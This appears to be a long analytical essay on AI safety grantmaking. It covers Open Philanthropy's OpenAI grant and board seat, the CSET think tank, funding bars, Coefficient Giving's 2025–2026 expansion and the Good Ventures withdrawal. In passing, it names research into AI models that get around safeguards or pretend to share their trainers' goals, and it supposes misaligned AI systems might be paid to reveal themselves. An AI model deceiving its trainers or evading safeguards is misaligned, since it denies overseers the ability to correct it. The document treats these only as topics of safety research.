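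When OpenAI launched, it stressed spreading AI as widely as possible, while Open Philanthropy thought some breakthroughs might have to stay secret. By 2017, Open Philanthropy's staff no longer knew of any clear disagreements between the two organisations, though they expected new ones.

Open Philanthropy disclosed that two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were researchers at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Their employment by the grant recipient matters because Open Philanthropy relied largely on its technical advisers' opinions to judge which laboratories were leading. Staff also consulted other laboratories and safety groups. In August 2017 Open Philanthropy stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with grantees, so readers can't check later grant pages for similar ties. Karnofsky joined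 Anthropic, the AI company that Dario Amodei leads, in 2025, according to the biographical entry *Holden Karnofsky*.

The grant to OpenAI drew criticism at once. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that it was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the money meant little to OpenAI, then OpenAI gained the public approval of a prominent safety funder.

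Later arguments have focused on what OpenAI would have done without the money. In the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one defender, who had reread messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky, saw effectively no chance that OpenAI wouldn't have started. The defender thought OpenAI would more likely have run short of money sooner and created its for-profit company before 2019, or received more from its first donors.

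A critic in the same discussion compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough. On its own, $30 million would buy a 26% chance of at least one breakthrough. If OpenAI already had $100 million to spend, the grant would raise its chance from about 63% to 73%. If it had $1 billion, the grant would make almost no difference. The original donors had promised up to $1 billion, so the grant's effect depends on how much of that OpenAI could have used. The defender rejected the comparison, pointing out that investors often back a research company on smaller signs of progress.

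If the defender is right, the money itself did little harm or good, and the grant has to be judged by what the board seat achieved. There is little evidence about that. The defender said that Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but also that a director's influence is hard to establish, and named no decision that OpenAI made differently because of him. Open Philanthropy was right that OpenAI would become extremely important. That makes the seat look more valuable, but it also means the grant did more harm if it helped OpenAI speed up AI development or gave it an undeserved reputation for safety.

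### The Georgetown think tank

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in Washington. Georgetown announced the centre in *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*. Even if Open Philanthropy spent 1,000 hours investigating the grant, it would have allocated $55,000 per hour of investigation.

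The money paid for analysts who would write reports, brief officials and prepare people for government jobs. Jason Matheny, the founding director, had run the US intelligence agencies' research organisation, and other founders came from the CIA, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. Helen Toner, the director of strategy, had worked at Open Philanthropy.

Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* explains the reasons for the grant. Staff believed that US security officials often confused technological superiority with security, even though a lead over rivals does not prevent accidents and pursuing one can start an arms race. Better advice might correct this before governments made large decisions about AI. Staff also listed risks of the grant. It might be too early to give useful advice, or the centre might draw attention to AI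 and prompt premature regulation. If Matheny left, Open Philanthropy would have to reconsider its support.

Matheny left CSET and later became head of RAND. By 2021 CSET's director was Dewey Murdick, who had led its data science. Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million that August, bringing its total grants to the center to about $102 million.

In a 2021 statement, CSET said it had more than 50 full-time staff and had published more than 120 reports. Former staff were working at the National Security Council, at the White House science office and in Congress. The White House, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the National Security Commission on AI had cited its research.

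This is good evidence that CSET reached its intended audience, but weaker evidence that it influenced policy, because officials can cite a report without changing their minds. Matheny sat on the AI commission, so the commission's citations aren't independent of him. Some of CSET's staff had worked in government before and might have returned without CSET. It is even harder to establish whether US policy became any safer as a result.

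When AI risk became a major political subject in 2023, journalists asked whether Open Philanthropy had too much influence over the debate. In its review of that year, it called these questions healthy and replied that the groups it funded disagreed profoundly with one another. For example, one group had found that AI models could help people with little training develop new pathogens, while another, RAND, had found that the models then available didn't increase the risk of a biological attack.

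### How the rest of the money was spread

Open Philanthropy's public database listed about $336 million in AI safety grants by roughly the end of 2023, or 12% of all its giving. The average grant was $1.67 million, which implies about 200 grants, but the median was only $257,000. The table lists two large grants and some smaller ones. The shares are approximate and are based on the assumption that the total covers everything listed under the AI programme.

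| Recipient | Kind of work | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET (three grants, 2019 and 2021) | Policy | $101.9m | 30% |
| OpenAI (2017) | AI laboratory | $30m | 9% |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley (2021) | Academic research | $11m over 5 years | 3% |
| Epoch AI (2023) | Data on AI progress | $6.9m | 2% |
| Center for AI Safety (2023) | Research and public statements | $4m | 1% |
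| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2017) | Independent research | $3.75m over 3 years | 1% |
| EleutherAI (2023) | Research on how models work inside | $2.6m | 0.8% |
| MATS, through the company Conjecture (2023) | Training researchers | $245,000 | 0.1% |

CSET and OpenAI together received nearly 40% of the money, and the other grants averaged about $1 million each. Some of those grants went to groups with very different ideas about the problem. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* records unrestricted money for the ongoing work of that institute, one of the oldest groups in the field. Open Philanthropy also gave $2.6 million to buy computing power for the laboratory of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley.

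The database understates spending on training, because a separate programme for building the field paid for many courses and fellowships. It also generally omits grants that Open Philanthropy recommended to donors other than Good Ventures. Those donors supplied about 15% of the money Open Philanthropy raised or directed across all causes in 2024.

Within technical research, spending shifted towards testing what AI models can do. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (2024) sorted the database's grants by subject, mostly from their titles. By October 2024, the database listed $28 million in technical grants for the year, 68% of it for evaluations and benchmarks. Other technical grants had fallen from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023, and were on course to total $10.8 million in 2024.

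The real drop was probably smaller. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, put technical commitments for the whole of 2024 at roughly $50 million, of which about $25 million went to benchmarks for AI agents. If the remaining $25 million or so went to other technical work, the drop since 2022 was about 60%. The two sources may also define technical work differently.

One concern in the 2024 analysis was that evaluations would show when dangerous AI had arrived but do nothing to stop it. But an evaluation can be useful if it leads a company or government to act, and by Berger's account the US and UK governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of the new benchmarks. Few of the grants directly funded ways to keep dangerous AI under control.

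### How the bar was reset

During 2022 Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by about half, largely because Meta's share price dropped. In November the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and the many projects its founder had supported began looking for new donors. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments to its "longtermist" causes, which were AI risk, pandemics and the growth of the effective altruism community. It kept making some grants, mostly urgent ones that seemed highly likely to meet its new standard for funding.

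Karnofsky (2023) explained in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* how he and his colleagues chose that standard. Team leaders ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months, along with some made by funders linked to FTX. They combined rough estimates of impact with intuition, and sometimes ranked the first million dollars of a grant above the next. Karnofsky merged their lists and divided the result into tiers.

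He then worked out how much Open Philanthropy could afford to spend. With a real return of 5% a year, spending about 8% of the starting capital each year would use it up in 20 years, and spending 5.5% would make it last 50. He assumed that longtermist causes would eventually get 30% to 50% of the organisation's money. On this basis, he and his colleagues decided to fund everything at least as good as tier 4, and to fund tier 5 only under certain conditions, one of which was that the grant shouldn't take a huge amount of time to investigate.

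About 40% of the previous 18 months' spending would have reached tier 4, and 70% would have reached tier 5. So for nearly a third of the money, Open Philanthropy's decision to make a grant could now depend on how long the investigation would take. In the model of evaluation costs, such a grant has a value v only slightly above v₀, and a long investigation is enough to push it below the bar.

Karnofsky called the exercise "very messy". In theory he would have preferred to estimate how much good each present and future grant would do per dollar, but earlier attempts had not produced numbers he trusted enough to act on. A better attempt would have taken time he wanted to spend finding and evaluating grants.

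He could say little publicly about the bar, because it was defined by comparison with particular grants that only his staff knew well. Some readers asked him to publish the tiers. One, who worked with the charity incubator Charity Entrepreneurship, said uncertainty about future funding made the incubator more hesitant to start new longtermist organisations. If so, the secrecy of the bar kept some projects from reaching a grantmaker. Others objected that readers would mistake a ranking of grants for a ranking of organisations, and that checking the list with more than 100 recipients would take a lot of senior staff time.

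By early 2024 Open Philanthropy had recovered about half of its losses. It kept its higher bar for funding but planned to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years if it could find enough good grants. It estimated that the supply of projects above the bar had been growing by around 50% a year, though perhaps more slowly recently. In 2023 it had mostly added staff, and its grants for catastrophic risks had not yet grown much.

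### The admission in the 2024 review

In his March 2025 annual review, Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy's rate of spending on technical safety, with $50 million committed in 2024, was "too slow". He thought the organisation should have expanded this work earlier and said it was now trying to catch up. He blamed difficulty hiring qualified senior staff and disappointment with the results of earlier technical grants. He added that the organisation had been slow to see how progress in AI was changing what such research could achieve. More capable models let researchers test predictions about dangerous behaviour that had previously been theoretical.

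A shortage of money isn't among these reasons. The hiring problem was severe. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had managed the technical grants, decided in 2024 to focus on tracking AI progress, and a search for an experienced outsider to replace her failed. Peter Favaloro took over late in the year. For several years, nobody at the organisation was clearly responsible for information security, which includes protecting AI models from theft, although staff had recognised its importance early.

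While he was building the new technical team, Favaloro responded to a forum post that suggested Open Philanthropy had perhaps one full-time grantmaker for technical safety. He agreed that its grants had been "too bottlenecked by our grantmaking capacity". But when his colleagues looked for what they were missing, they were surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to fund. Open Philanthropy therefore needed more staff to read proposals and also people who could help researchers turn early ideas into projects.

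Disappointment with past grants is a different kind of reason, since it concerns how much good the money would do. Disappointing results are also hard for a hits-based funder to interpret, because it expects most of its grants to fail and can't easily tell a poor field from bad luck. A larger staff of technical grantmakers might have noticed sooner that the field was improving. If so, the staff shortage also helped keep Open Philanthropy's estimate of the work's value too low.

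The new team opened a call for proposals in early 2025, aiming to allocate at least $40 million within a few months. That was almost as much as Open Philanthropy had committed to technical safety in all of 2024.

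## Coefficient Giving's expansion in 2025 and 2026

If a shortage of grantmakers was keeping good technical projects from getting money, hiring more grantmakers should have produced more grants of the same quality. Coefficient Giving tripled its technical team in a year and then cut the number of checks on each grant, and its commitments to AI safety rose about sixfold between 2024 and 2026. This is only a rough test, because the research field, the supply of money and the staff's sense of urgency were all changing at the same time.

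### The 2025 call for research proposals

The expansion began with the technical team's $40 million call for proposals. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2025), or RFP, listed 21 research areas and said staff could spend substantially more if enough applications were good. The areas included tests of whether models can get around their safeguards, experiments on models that pretend to share their trainers' goals, methods for reading what happens inside a model, and ways to estimate the chance of rare failures.

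Applicants first sent a 300-word expression of interest, and staff aimed to answer within two weeks. If staff encouraged them, applicants then submitted plans and a budget. For a small grant, this and a short video call would usually be enough, and staff hoped to decide within about two months of receiving a full proposal. Most grants would be between $50,000 and $5 million. The short first step saves time for both applicants and staff. If staff need ten minutes to read 300 words and three hours to read a full proposal, they can turn down 400 weak applications in about 67 hours instead of 1,200.

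Staff starred the areas they most wanted to fund and set a higher bar for three others: designing more transparent models, clarifying the risks of powerful AI through conceptual research, and finding entirely new ways to align superintelligence. They acknowledged that the list favoured subjects their evaluators already knew and wasn't meant to rank areas by importance. Applicants with good ideas in unfamiliar areas were therefore at a disadvantage.

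Open Philanthropy (2025) called the RFP partly an experiment to measure demand for such funding. Its page for the call doesn't give the number of applications or grants, but figures from a similar British programme give a rough indication of demand. The Alignment Project, run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, received more than 800 applications from 42 countries in its first round. The institute shortlisted 101 and announced 60 grants, so fewer than 8% of applications succeeded. These figures don't show how many of the unsuccessful applications deserved funding.

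### A technical team three times the size

Jake Mendel joined the technical team in late 2024 and described its growth a year later in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking*. The team had made $40 million of grants in 2024 and would make more than $140 million in 2025, with only three people investigating them. That is about $47 million per investigator, or $23,000 for each hour of a 2,000-hour year. By comparison, Coefficient Giving's recruitment page *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists* (2026) gives an average of more than $10 million a year for each grantmaker working on AI or biosecurity.

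By Mendel's account, the team's headcount and its grants had both roughly tripled, while the distribution of impact per dollar had stayed about the same. A funder that triples its spending would normally expect to fund weaker projects. If quality did hold steady, good projects had probably been going unfunded because nobody had found or examined them.

Mendel presented this as the team's opinion. The team couldn't have measured it yet because most of the 2025 grants were less than a year old. The people judging the grants had also chosen them and were trying to recruit colleagues. A fairer check would be to have outside researchers rank a sample of 2024 and 2025 grants with the dates removed. Coefficient could also compare what investigators predict when they recommend a grant with what the recipient later achieves, but Mendel reported neither comparison.

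Even if the claim is right, the extra staff may not be the only cause. More capable AI models had made safety experiments more useful, so the average proposal may have improved as the team grew. Senior staff had also decided that they had been spending too slowly, which may have made them more willing to approve grants. A few large grants to well-known groups can also raise the total without much extra evaluation. In November 2025, the technical programme gave Redwood a grant that TNW put at $36.6 million, which is 23% of what Coefficient reports for technical research that year. FAR.AI, another established research group, raised more than $30 million in 2025 from several funders, including Coefficient, according to its announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*.

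Single cases give better evidence that an individual grantmaker can matter. About a year before Mendel's post, the researcher Jason Gross asked him for $10,000 to pay for computing. Mendel encouraged him to make grander plans, and after several conversations gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million. They then founded Theorem, a company that develops ways to prove mathematically that software does what it should, and raised money from investors. Both say that they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant. The original request was too small to justify much of a grantmaker's time, but the conversations led to one a hundred times as large. Raising money from investors doesn't show that Theorem has made AI safer, though, and Mendel chose the example to attract applicants.

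A colleague commented that without Mendel the team would have made fewer and weaker grants in theory and in interpretability, the study of how models work inside, because the colleague knew those fields less well. This would explain how a larger team could keep up the quality of its grants, since each new grantmaker can find excellent projects in another field instead of funding weaker ones in the fields already covered.

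It would also mean that fields without a specialist at Coefficient stay neglected. Another commenter, who had three calls with Coefficient's staff, thought few of them understood the theories of researchers who focus on the hardest parts of alignment, and that they therefore mostly didn't fund the projects those researchers favour. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders* makes a similar complaint and recommends that Coefficient hire people who can judge conceptual research on its technical merit instead of relying on signals such as credentials. Coefficient's grantmakers might answer that they understand this research and find it unpromising. The higher bar for conceptual work in the 2025 RFP is consistent with either explanation.

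### Faster approvals and larger grants

In the spring of 2026, Coefficient Giving began a project to speed up its grantmaking. Staff shortened investigations and dropped steps that caused delay, especially for grants clearly above the funding bar. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator. In one case, it approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, 12 days after first speaking with him. The money will help him set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

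The head of Coefficient's AI and biosecurity grantmaking said Coefficient was hurrying mainly because transformative AI may arrive within a few years and because many new donors may soon enter the field. Organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use large sums well, so money they receive now is worth more than money they receive in two years.

Coefficient's totals depend heavily on what they cover:

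| Scope | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety research | $46m | $157m | No figure |
| Technical safety, security and field-building | $168m | $351m | Over $1bn expected |
| Grants by the AI governance and policy team | No figure | Over $140m | No figure |
| Biosecurity | $30m | $65m | Over $150m by September |

These amounts can't simply be added together, because the $351 million includes technical research and may include some of the governance team's grants for information security.

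In August 2026, Coefficient committed $352 million to technical safety, security and field-building, slightly more than in all of 2025. Much of the growth came from larger grants. As of September, most of Coefficient's grants above $20 million for reducing global catastrophic risks had been made in 2026. Large grants that year included $160 million for the new research organisation Resolution, more than $70 million for Redwood, $68 million for Epoch AI, and $50 million for Kairos, which helps talented people enter the field.

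These four grants and the $10 million for Tsimerman total at least $358 million, more than the $351 million total for 2025. A funder can therefore double its commitments with five decisions, so rising totals don't show that Coefficient is examining many more projects. Under the model of evaluation costs, a funder with too few grantmakers will favour large grants, so Coefficient's spending in 2026 is what one would expect if it were still short of grantmakers. Coefficient says it is still short of them and that staff time remains the main limit on what it can achieve.

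### Resolution, Redwood and Epoch

Resolution, formerly called Sequent, aims to find ways of aligning AI that people can trust more than today's methods, partly by using AI to automate the research. Its founders include Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Murfet of Timaeus, a group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment. Resolution says several of their colleagues have joined them. *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (Pirate Wires, 2026) puts the grant at around four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it launched as a nonprofit.

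Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that Coefficient has committed $108 million, and that the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. The grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. Coefficient is the only funder for now, though Resolution hopes to raise larger sums from several sources later. Resolution will pass on a small part of the money to other alignment researchers and to shared services that the field depends on.

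Coefficient held back nearly a third of the grant, which let it decide quickly and leave some of its checking until later. But the conditions for releasing the rest, as Resolution describes them, concern its ability to use the money and don't directly depend on whether its research succeeds. The grant's counterfactual impact is also uncertain. Many of the researchers already worked on alignment, so the impact depends on how much more they achieve together, with more computing power and higher pay, than they would have in their previous jobs. Some came from the team that ran the British Alignment Project, so the grant may have drawn experienced evaluators away from another funder.

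Redwood and Epoch were much easier to judge because Coefficient had supported both before. Redwood's new grant covers two years and came less than a year after its $36.6 million award. Epoch's grant covers three years, and Epoch plans to use that time to roughly triple its capacity, expand its work on data and benchmarks, and study the economics of AI. According to Epoch AI's *Support us*, Coefficient had given it about $25 million between June 2022 and July 2026, so the renewal is 2.7 times the earlier grants combined. Epoch lists $22.7 million for October 2026, which is almost exactly a third of the new commitment and presumably the first year's payment. It received $451,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund that same month, about a fiftieth as much.

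Coefficient is especially proud of cases where its grantmakers encouraged organisations, such as Redwood and Epoch, to bring it bigger plans. It often encourages recipients to budget for more computing power and competitive salaries for top researchers. This may help a good organisation that has grown used to scarcity, but it makes it harder to judge how much more funding the organisation could use well, because a budget is weaker evidence of need if the funder has suggested asking for more.

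### What speed saves and what it risks

Starting a 20-person organisation two months earlier gains 40 person-months of work, which matters more if the work can only be useful for a few more years. Shorter investigations also let each grantmaker handle more projects. In the earlier example, where an hour of a grantmaker's time was worth 25,000 units of good, a $50,000 grant had to do 11 units of good per dollar if it took 20 hours to evaluate, but would have to do only 6 if it took 10. Small projects should therefore gain the most if Coefficient speeds up their investigations too, but the examples it has published are all large grants.

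The risk is that one reviewer will catch fewer mistakes than two. If investigators approve 20% of bad proposals and each reviewer independently catches half of those, 5% get through with two reviewers and 10% with one. The real difference is probably smaller, because reviewers rely on the investigator's account and are likely to miss the same problems. In arguing for hits-based giving, Karnofsky also favoured leaving decisions to the person who knew the field best.

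Speed is harder to justify for the largest grants. At the technical team's 2025 rate, forty more hours of checking would delay about $930,000 of other grants, less than 0.6% of Resolution's $160 million. Those hours would probably be worthwhile if they improved the grant's expected result by even 1%. If a second person did the checking at the same time, it wouldn't delay the decision much.

Fast approval also works best when the applicant's reputation can replace part of the investigation. Irving and Tsimerman were eminent in their fields, and Redwood and Epoch had long track records. Kairos is a partial exception because it was only about two years old. None of these grants shows whether the new process helps a founder whom nobody at Coefficient knows.

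### Alexander asks why the money sits idle

In May 2026, Luke Muehlhauser appealed for job applicants in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. He warned that if Coefficient hired one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars would usually sit in an account for another year. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that he could immediately name five organisations that could each put another $10 million to good use: the research groups Palisade, Apollo and METR, the training programme MATS, and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI.

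Alexander had sometimes served as a judge for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose part-time judges spend a month or two on applications and then allocate millions of dollars. He argued that Coefficient should be able to use the same method if it works, and that the fund does harm and should stop if judging grants is too hard for part-timers. He couldn't see how the fund could be useful while Coefficient was desperate for grantmakers and these organisations still needed money.

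Muehlhauser answered the next day, without discussing particular groups. He gave four reasons why an organisation might lack money even when Coefficient thinks it performs well:

- It wants to depend less on Coefficient, and money from other donors is scarcer.
- Its extra spending would do some good, but less per dollar than Coefficient's funding bar requires.
- It has found new uses for money since its last grant, and Coefficient can't reassess every recipient every few months.
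- It is waiting for a renewal or a larger grant, and nobody has time to investigate.

An organisation's wish for independence from Coefficient is unrelated to evaluation, so hiring more grantmakers there wouldn't change it. That wish makes other donors' money unusually valuable. If an organisation will take at most 80% of its budget from Coefficient, each extra $1 million from someone else lets it accept another $4 million from Coefficient. The Survival and Flourishing Fund could therefore be useful even to groups that Coefficient would be willing to fund in full. Muehlhauser didn't say how many recipients set such limits.

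The funding bar is a partial answer to Alexander's challenge, because he had argued only that the extra money would do more good than harm. A funder also has to ask whether the same dollar could do more good later. But when a funder has unspent money, the bar depends on how much good that money could do later, and Coefficient itself argues that organisations can do more with money now than in two years. If a dollar earned 5% a year for two years but then did 30% less good because the field was richer and had less time left, waiting would achieve only 77% as much as spending the dollar on today's weakest acceptable grant, and Coefficient should lower its bar. Outsiders can't check whether it has done so because the bar isn't public.

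Coefficient's staff lack time to reassess recipients, but Coefficient could ease the problem without hiring anyone. It could approve a larger sum at the start and release part of it when the organisation reaches an agreed size, much as it has done for Resolution. Redwood's two grants within a year show that staff do find time to reassess an organisation they rate highly.

The queue of organisations waiting for an investigation is the clearest sign of a shortage of evaluators. Coefficient Giving (2026) likewise reported in its announcement of the hiring round that it had more promising opportunities than it could evaluate. But Muehlhauser did not say how long the queue is or what share of the waiting organisations eventually get a grant, so nobody outside Coefficient can tell how much good work the delay prevents.

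Other donors would benefit from knowing which reason applies. They have a stronger case for funding an organisation that is waiting its turn or wants independence than one that falls below Coefficient's bar, unless they disagree with Coefficient's judgement. One commenter suggested that Coefficient share this information with the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

Muehlhauser also offered an answer to Alexander's dilemma. The fund's judges choose among existing organisations that apply, many of which Coefficient has already examined and supported. His own new recruits would spend most of their time developing strategy and creating new organisations, which takes much longer. Part-time judges can therefore be useful even though Coefficient is short of staff. On this account, though, Coefficient could let part-timers judge more of the applications.

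### How real is the staff shortage?

Other readers questioned whether there was a shortage of grantmakers. Marcus Abramovitch estimated that about 1,400 people worked on AI safety and that there were 50 grantmakers. Each grantmaker would then cover 28 people, or about three organisations of average size, and he thought a grantmaker could handle more. A member of Coefficient's staff replied that the number of people who would work on AI safety if someone paid them was more relevant, and that grantmakers also advise organisations and help them recruit. Abramovitch wasn't convinced, because he thought many people would consider almost anyone a potential AI safety worker.

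Another commenter asked why Coefficient didn't investigate less thoroughly instead of hiring. Julian Hazell, a former Coefficient grantmaker, replied in June that AI safety funders already seemed to be demanding less rigour than a year earlier. Coefficient's changes that spring fit his impression.

The shortage also depends on Coefficient's hiring standard. Muehlhauser said it often ended hiring rounds with fewer recruits than planned because too few candidates met that standard, which he defended partly by saying that managers' time is scarce. An applicant later posted a rejection email in which Coefficient said it had received more than 1,500 applications, for a round meant to fill at least ten posts. Several commenters concluded that Coefficient had created its own bottleneck. The number of applications doesn't prove this, since many candidates may have been unsuitable.

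Whether a lower hiring standard would help depends on how much worse the extra recruits would be at choosing grants. Suppose a normal grant does 1.5 units of good per dollar, compared with 1 unit from holding the money for later. A recruit whose choices were 20% worse would do 1.2 units per dollar, so granting $30 million would do 6 million more units of good than holding it. If a manager who normally grants $15,000 an hour spent 200 hours supervising that recruit, the loss would be 1.5 million units, so Coefficient should still hire the recruit. But a recruit whose choices were more than a third worse would do less good than holding the money, even before counting the manager's time. Mendel, whose team also kept a high standard, acknowledged that the team might be making the wrong trade-off.

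MATS offers fellowships with Coefficient's technical team, which let Coefficient try people out before hiring them. Fellows help lead investigations and look for new projects. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* says they will have about as much freedom as a new grantmaker.

### Why Coefficient closed its governance call

The technical team's 2025 RFP ended on a planned date, but the AI governance team had hoped to keep its own open indefinitely. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance covered six subjects, including law, international agreements and the policies of AI companies. Staff had warned that they might have to pause it if they couldn't evaluate all the applications. They closed it in January 2026, explaining that they would instead spend more time looking for important gaps and filling them. Muehlhauser, who leads the team, later said he would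 have preferred to have enough staff to run the RFP and do this work too.

Limited staff time clearly shut out applicants in this case. The call's expression of interest took only about an hour, and a full proposal, if staff invited one, took another two to six hours. First grants were usually $200,000 to $2 million a year. Staff wanted smaller projects to go to other funders but let them apply if those funders had refused them, which exposed the team to adverse selection.

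Creating a new organisation takes more staff time than judging applications, Muehlhauser wrote in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, so it must produce more surplus good per dollar to be an equally good use of that time. He reports strong success so far, including with founders from outside the team's existing networks. Aaron Scher, commenting on Muehlhauser's recruitment post, wanted much more evidence. Scher suspected that the field had plenty of money but few strong applicants, in which case the value of extra grantmakers would depend mainly on whether they could create good projects.

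When Favaloro's team looked for opportunities it was missing, it had also found few excellent projects ready to fund, which supports Scher's description of the field. The governance team can compare the organisations it creates with those it funded through the call, but it will never see some of the proposals that would have arrived after January 2026. In September, Coefficient launched Project Tailwind to find and fund people who want to start ambitious AI safety organisations. Some of the people who would have sent those proposals can seek funding there instead, but it is of little use to someone with a modest research project.

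## What the largest donor will not or cannot fund

Coefficient Giving's governance team closed its call for proposals because it lacked the staff to evaluate them. But Coefficient would not fund some projects even if it had enough staff. Its main donors may not want to support them, US law may prevent a foundation from paying for them, or association with Coefficient may hurt them more than its money helps. Other donors can sometimes fund these projects instead.

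### The withdrawal of 2024

In June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding "a handful of sub-causes" and by default would not enter new causes in the near term. Those sub-causes made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. Open Philanthropy had planned to give about $700 million in 2023, and 5% of that would be $35 million a year, spread over causes from farm animals to AI.

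Good Ventures said that working in so many areas had "stretched us too thin". Its leaders needed a lot of time to engage with each area, and they wanted to concentrate on fewer strategies that they believed in more strongly. Good Ventures stressed that it, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision, and that the decision didn't reflect the value of the grantees' work. It accepted that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities.

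Neither organisation published a list of the sub-causes. The one area Alexander Berger named was research on whether digital minds, such as future AI systems, could deserve moral concern, which Open Philanthropy's staff had hoped to explore but Good Ventures would not fund. Grantees and other readers pieced together much of the rest, including the welfare of insects and wild animals. Todd's 2024 post on AI funding added many Republican-leaning think tanks and groups associated with the rationalist community. Some readers wanted a full list so that other donors could find the gaps without having to ask around.

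Berger also said that Open Philanthropy would set a higher bar for grants that might take up Good Ventures' limited time. A project more likely to need the donors' attention could therefore face a higher bar than another that did equal good per dollar. Grantmakers' time is limited too, but Open Philanthropy could get more of it by hiring, which it couldn't do for Moskovitz and Tuna's time.

### Moskovitz's reasons

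In comments on the announcement, Moskovitz said he believed the abandoned areas were all valuable in expectation. But supporting them also caused him stress and used up his energy, attention and political influence, which he called "more finite than capital". Many readers thought he meant bad publicity. He objected that this was too narrow, withdrew an early reply that he thought people had misunderstood, and asked them to quote him instead of paraphrasing.

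One of Moskovitz's examples came from San Francisco. In 2019 he and Tuna funded a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, the city's controversial district attorney. The grant was for unrelated work and Moskovitz hadn't voted for Boudin, but many residents still linked the two men, and a public clarification helped only a little. Moskovitz had once suggested funding an independent body that would make its own decisions about unusual grants, but his team persuaded him that critics would hold him responsible for those grants too.

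Moskovitz had a more specific objection to the rationalist community, whose members try to improve their own reasoning and worried about AI risk long before most people did. Many of them met through the online forum LessWrong. They value "decoupling", which means judging an idea separately from its associations and from the people who hold it. Moskovitz thought this habit made room for fringe views that he didn't want to support. He wrote that he didn't want to learn that someone he loathed had received a platform and "discover I paid for the platform".

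Moskovitz first tried to exclude only particular grants. But his impressions at the time of a grant didn't predict well enough whether he would later regret it, so he excluded more broadly. A donor who can't reliably tell the acceptable projects in a category from the others may refuse the whole category and lose some good ones. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called it extreme to blacklist a whole community and asked Moskovitz to judge his work by its effect on AI risk.

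Moskovitz said that he cared about digital minds, but feared that funding research on them would make people think AI safety was about machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films. Most of the dangers don't depend on consciousness. He hoped that another donor would pay for the research, which didn't need much money at that stage.

Readers disagreed about how urgent the subject was. Ozzie Gooen thought most of the questions could wait until much more capable AI could help answer them. Vasco Grilo replied that people could have said the same about farm animals, and that factory farming is hard to undo now that so many people depend on it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood saw a more immediate use for the research. If AI systems have preferences, he suggested, people might pay them to reveal that they are misaligned. Another commenter doubted that an AI would trust such an offer, since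 it could easily be a trick.

### What happened to Lightcone and other groups

Lightcone Infrastructure, Habryka's organisation, runs LessWrong and Lighthaven, a conference campus in Berkeley. Open Philanthropy had begun to reduce its support before the announcement. Its *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* (2023) records grants of $2.96 million over two years. Of this, $2.59 million was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and $370,000 was an "exit grant" for everything else.

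According to Lightcone Infrastructure's *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, by late 2024 Good Ventures would no longer accept recommendations to fund Lightcone. Open Philanthropy couldn't use Good Ventures' money for groups that did almost any "rationality community building", even if this was a small part of their work and there were good independent reasons to support them.

A low opinion of LessWrong probably doesn't explain this. In 2020 Open Philanthropy asked people doing good work in its priority areas what had helped them, and used their answers to estimate what each organisation spent per unit of impact. By Lightcone Infrastructure's account, the figure was $46 for LessWrong, $88 for 80,000 Hours and $223 for the Centre for Effective Altruism and its forum. The survey was one of many things Open Philanthropy considered, and it predates the campus. Habryka said most of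 Open Philanthropy's AI staff thought LessWrong was well worth funding. He had an interest in saying so, but his claim fits Good Ventures' statement that it wasn't judging the value of the work.

Lightcone's budget fell from $8 million a year to $3 million, but much of the drop came in 2023, before the announcement. Another large funder, the FTX Future Fund, had collapsed, and Lightcone eventually returned about half of the money that fund had given it and spent another 15% on legal fees. Of its three main funders, only the Survival and Flourishing Fund remained. Half of that fund's future support would go towards repaying an advance, which left Lightcone with roughly a sixth of its former funding.

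Private donors then kept Lightcone Infrastructure going. It needed $3.1 million in donations in 2025 and received almost exactly that. In December 2025, it asked for $2 million for the next year and expected to close if it raised less than $1.4 million.

Unclear limits may have stopped other projects from reaching Good Ventures. In the podcast *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, Habryka claimed that a project had to be *obviously* low in reputational risk, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts warned that the episode was one-sided. If Habryka is right, Moskovitz would have accepted some of the refused projects, and better communication could have gotten them funded.

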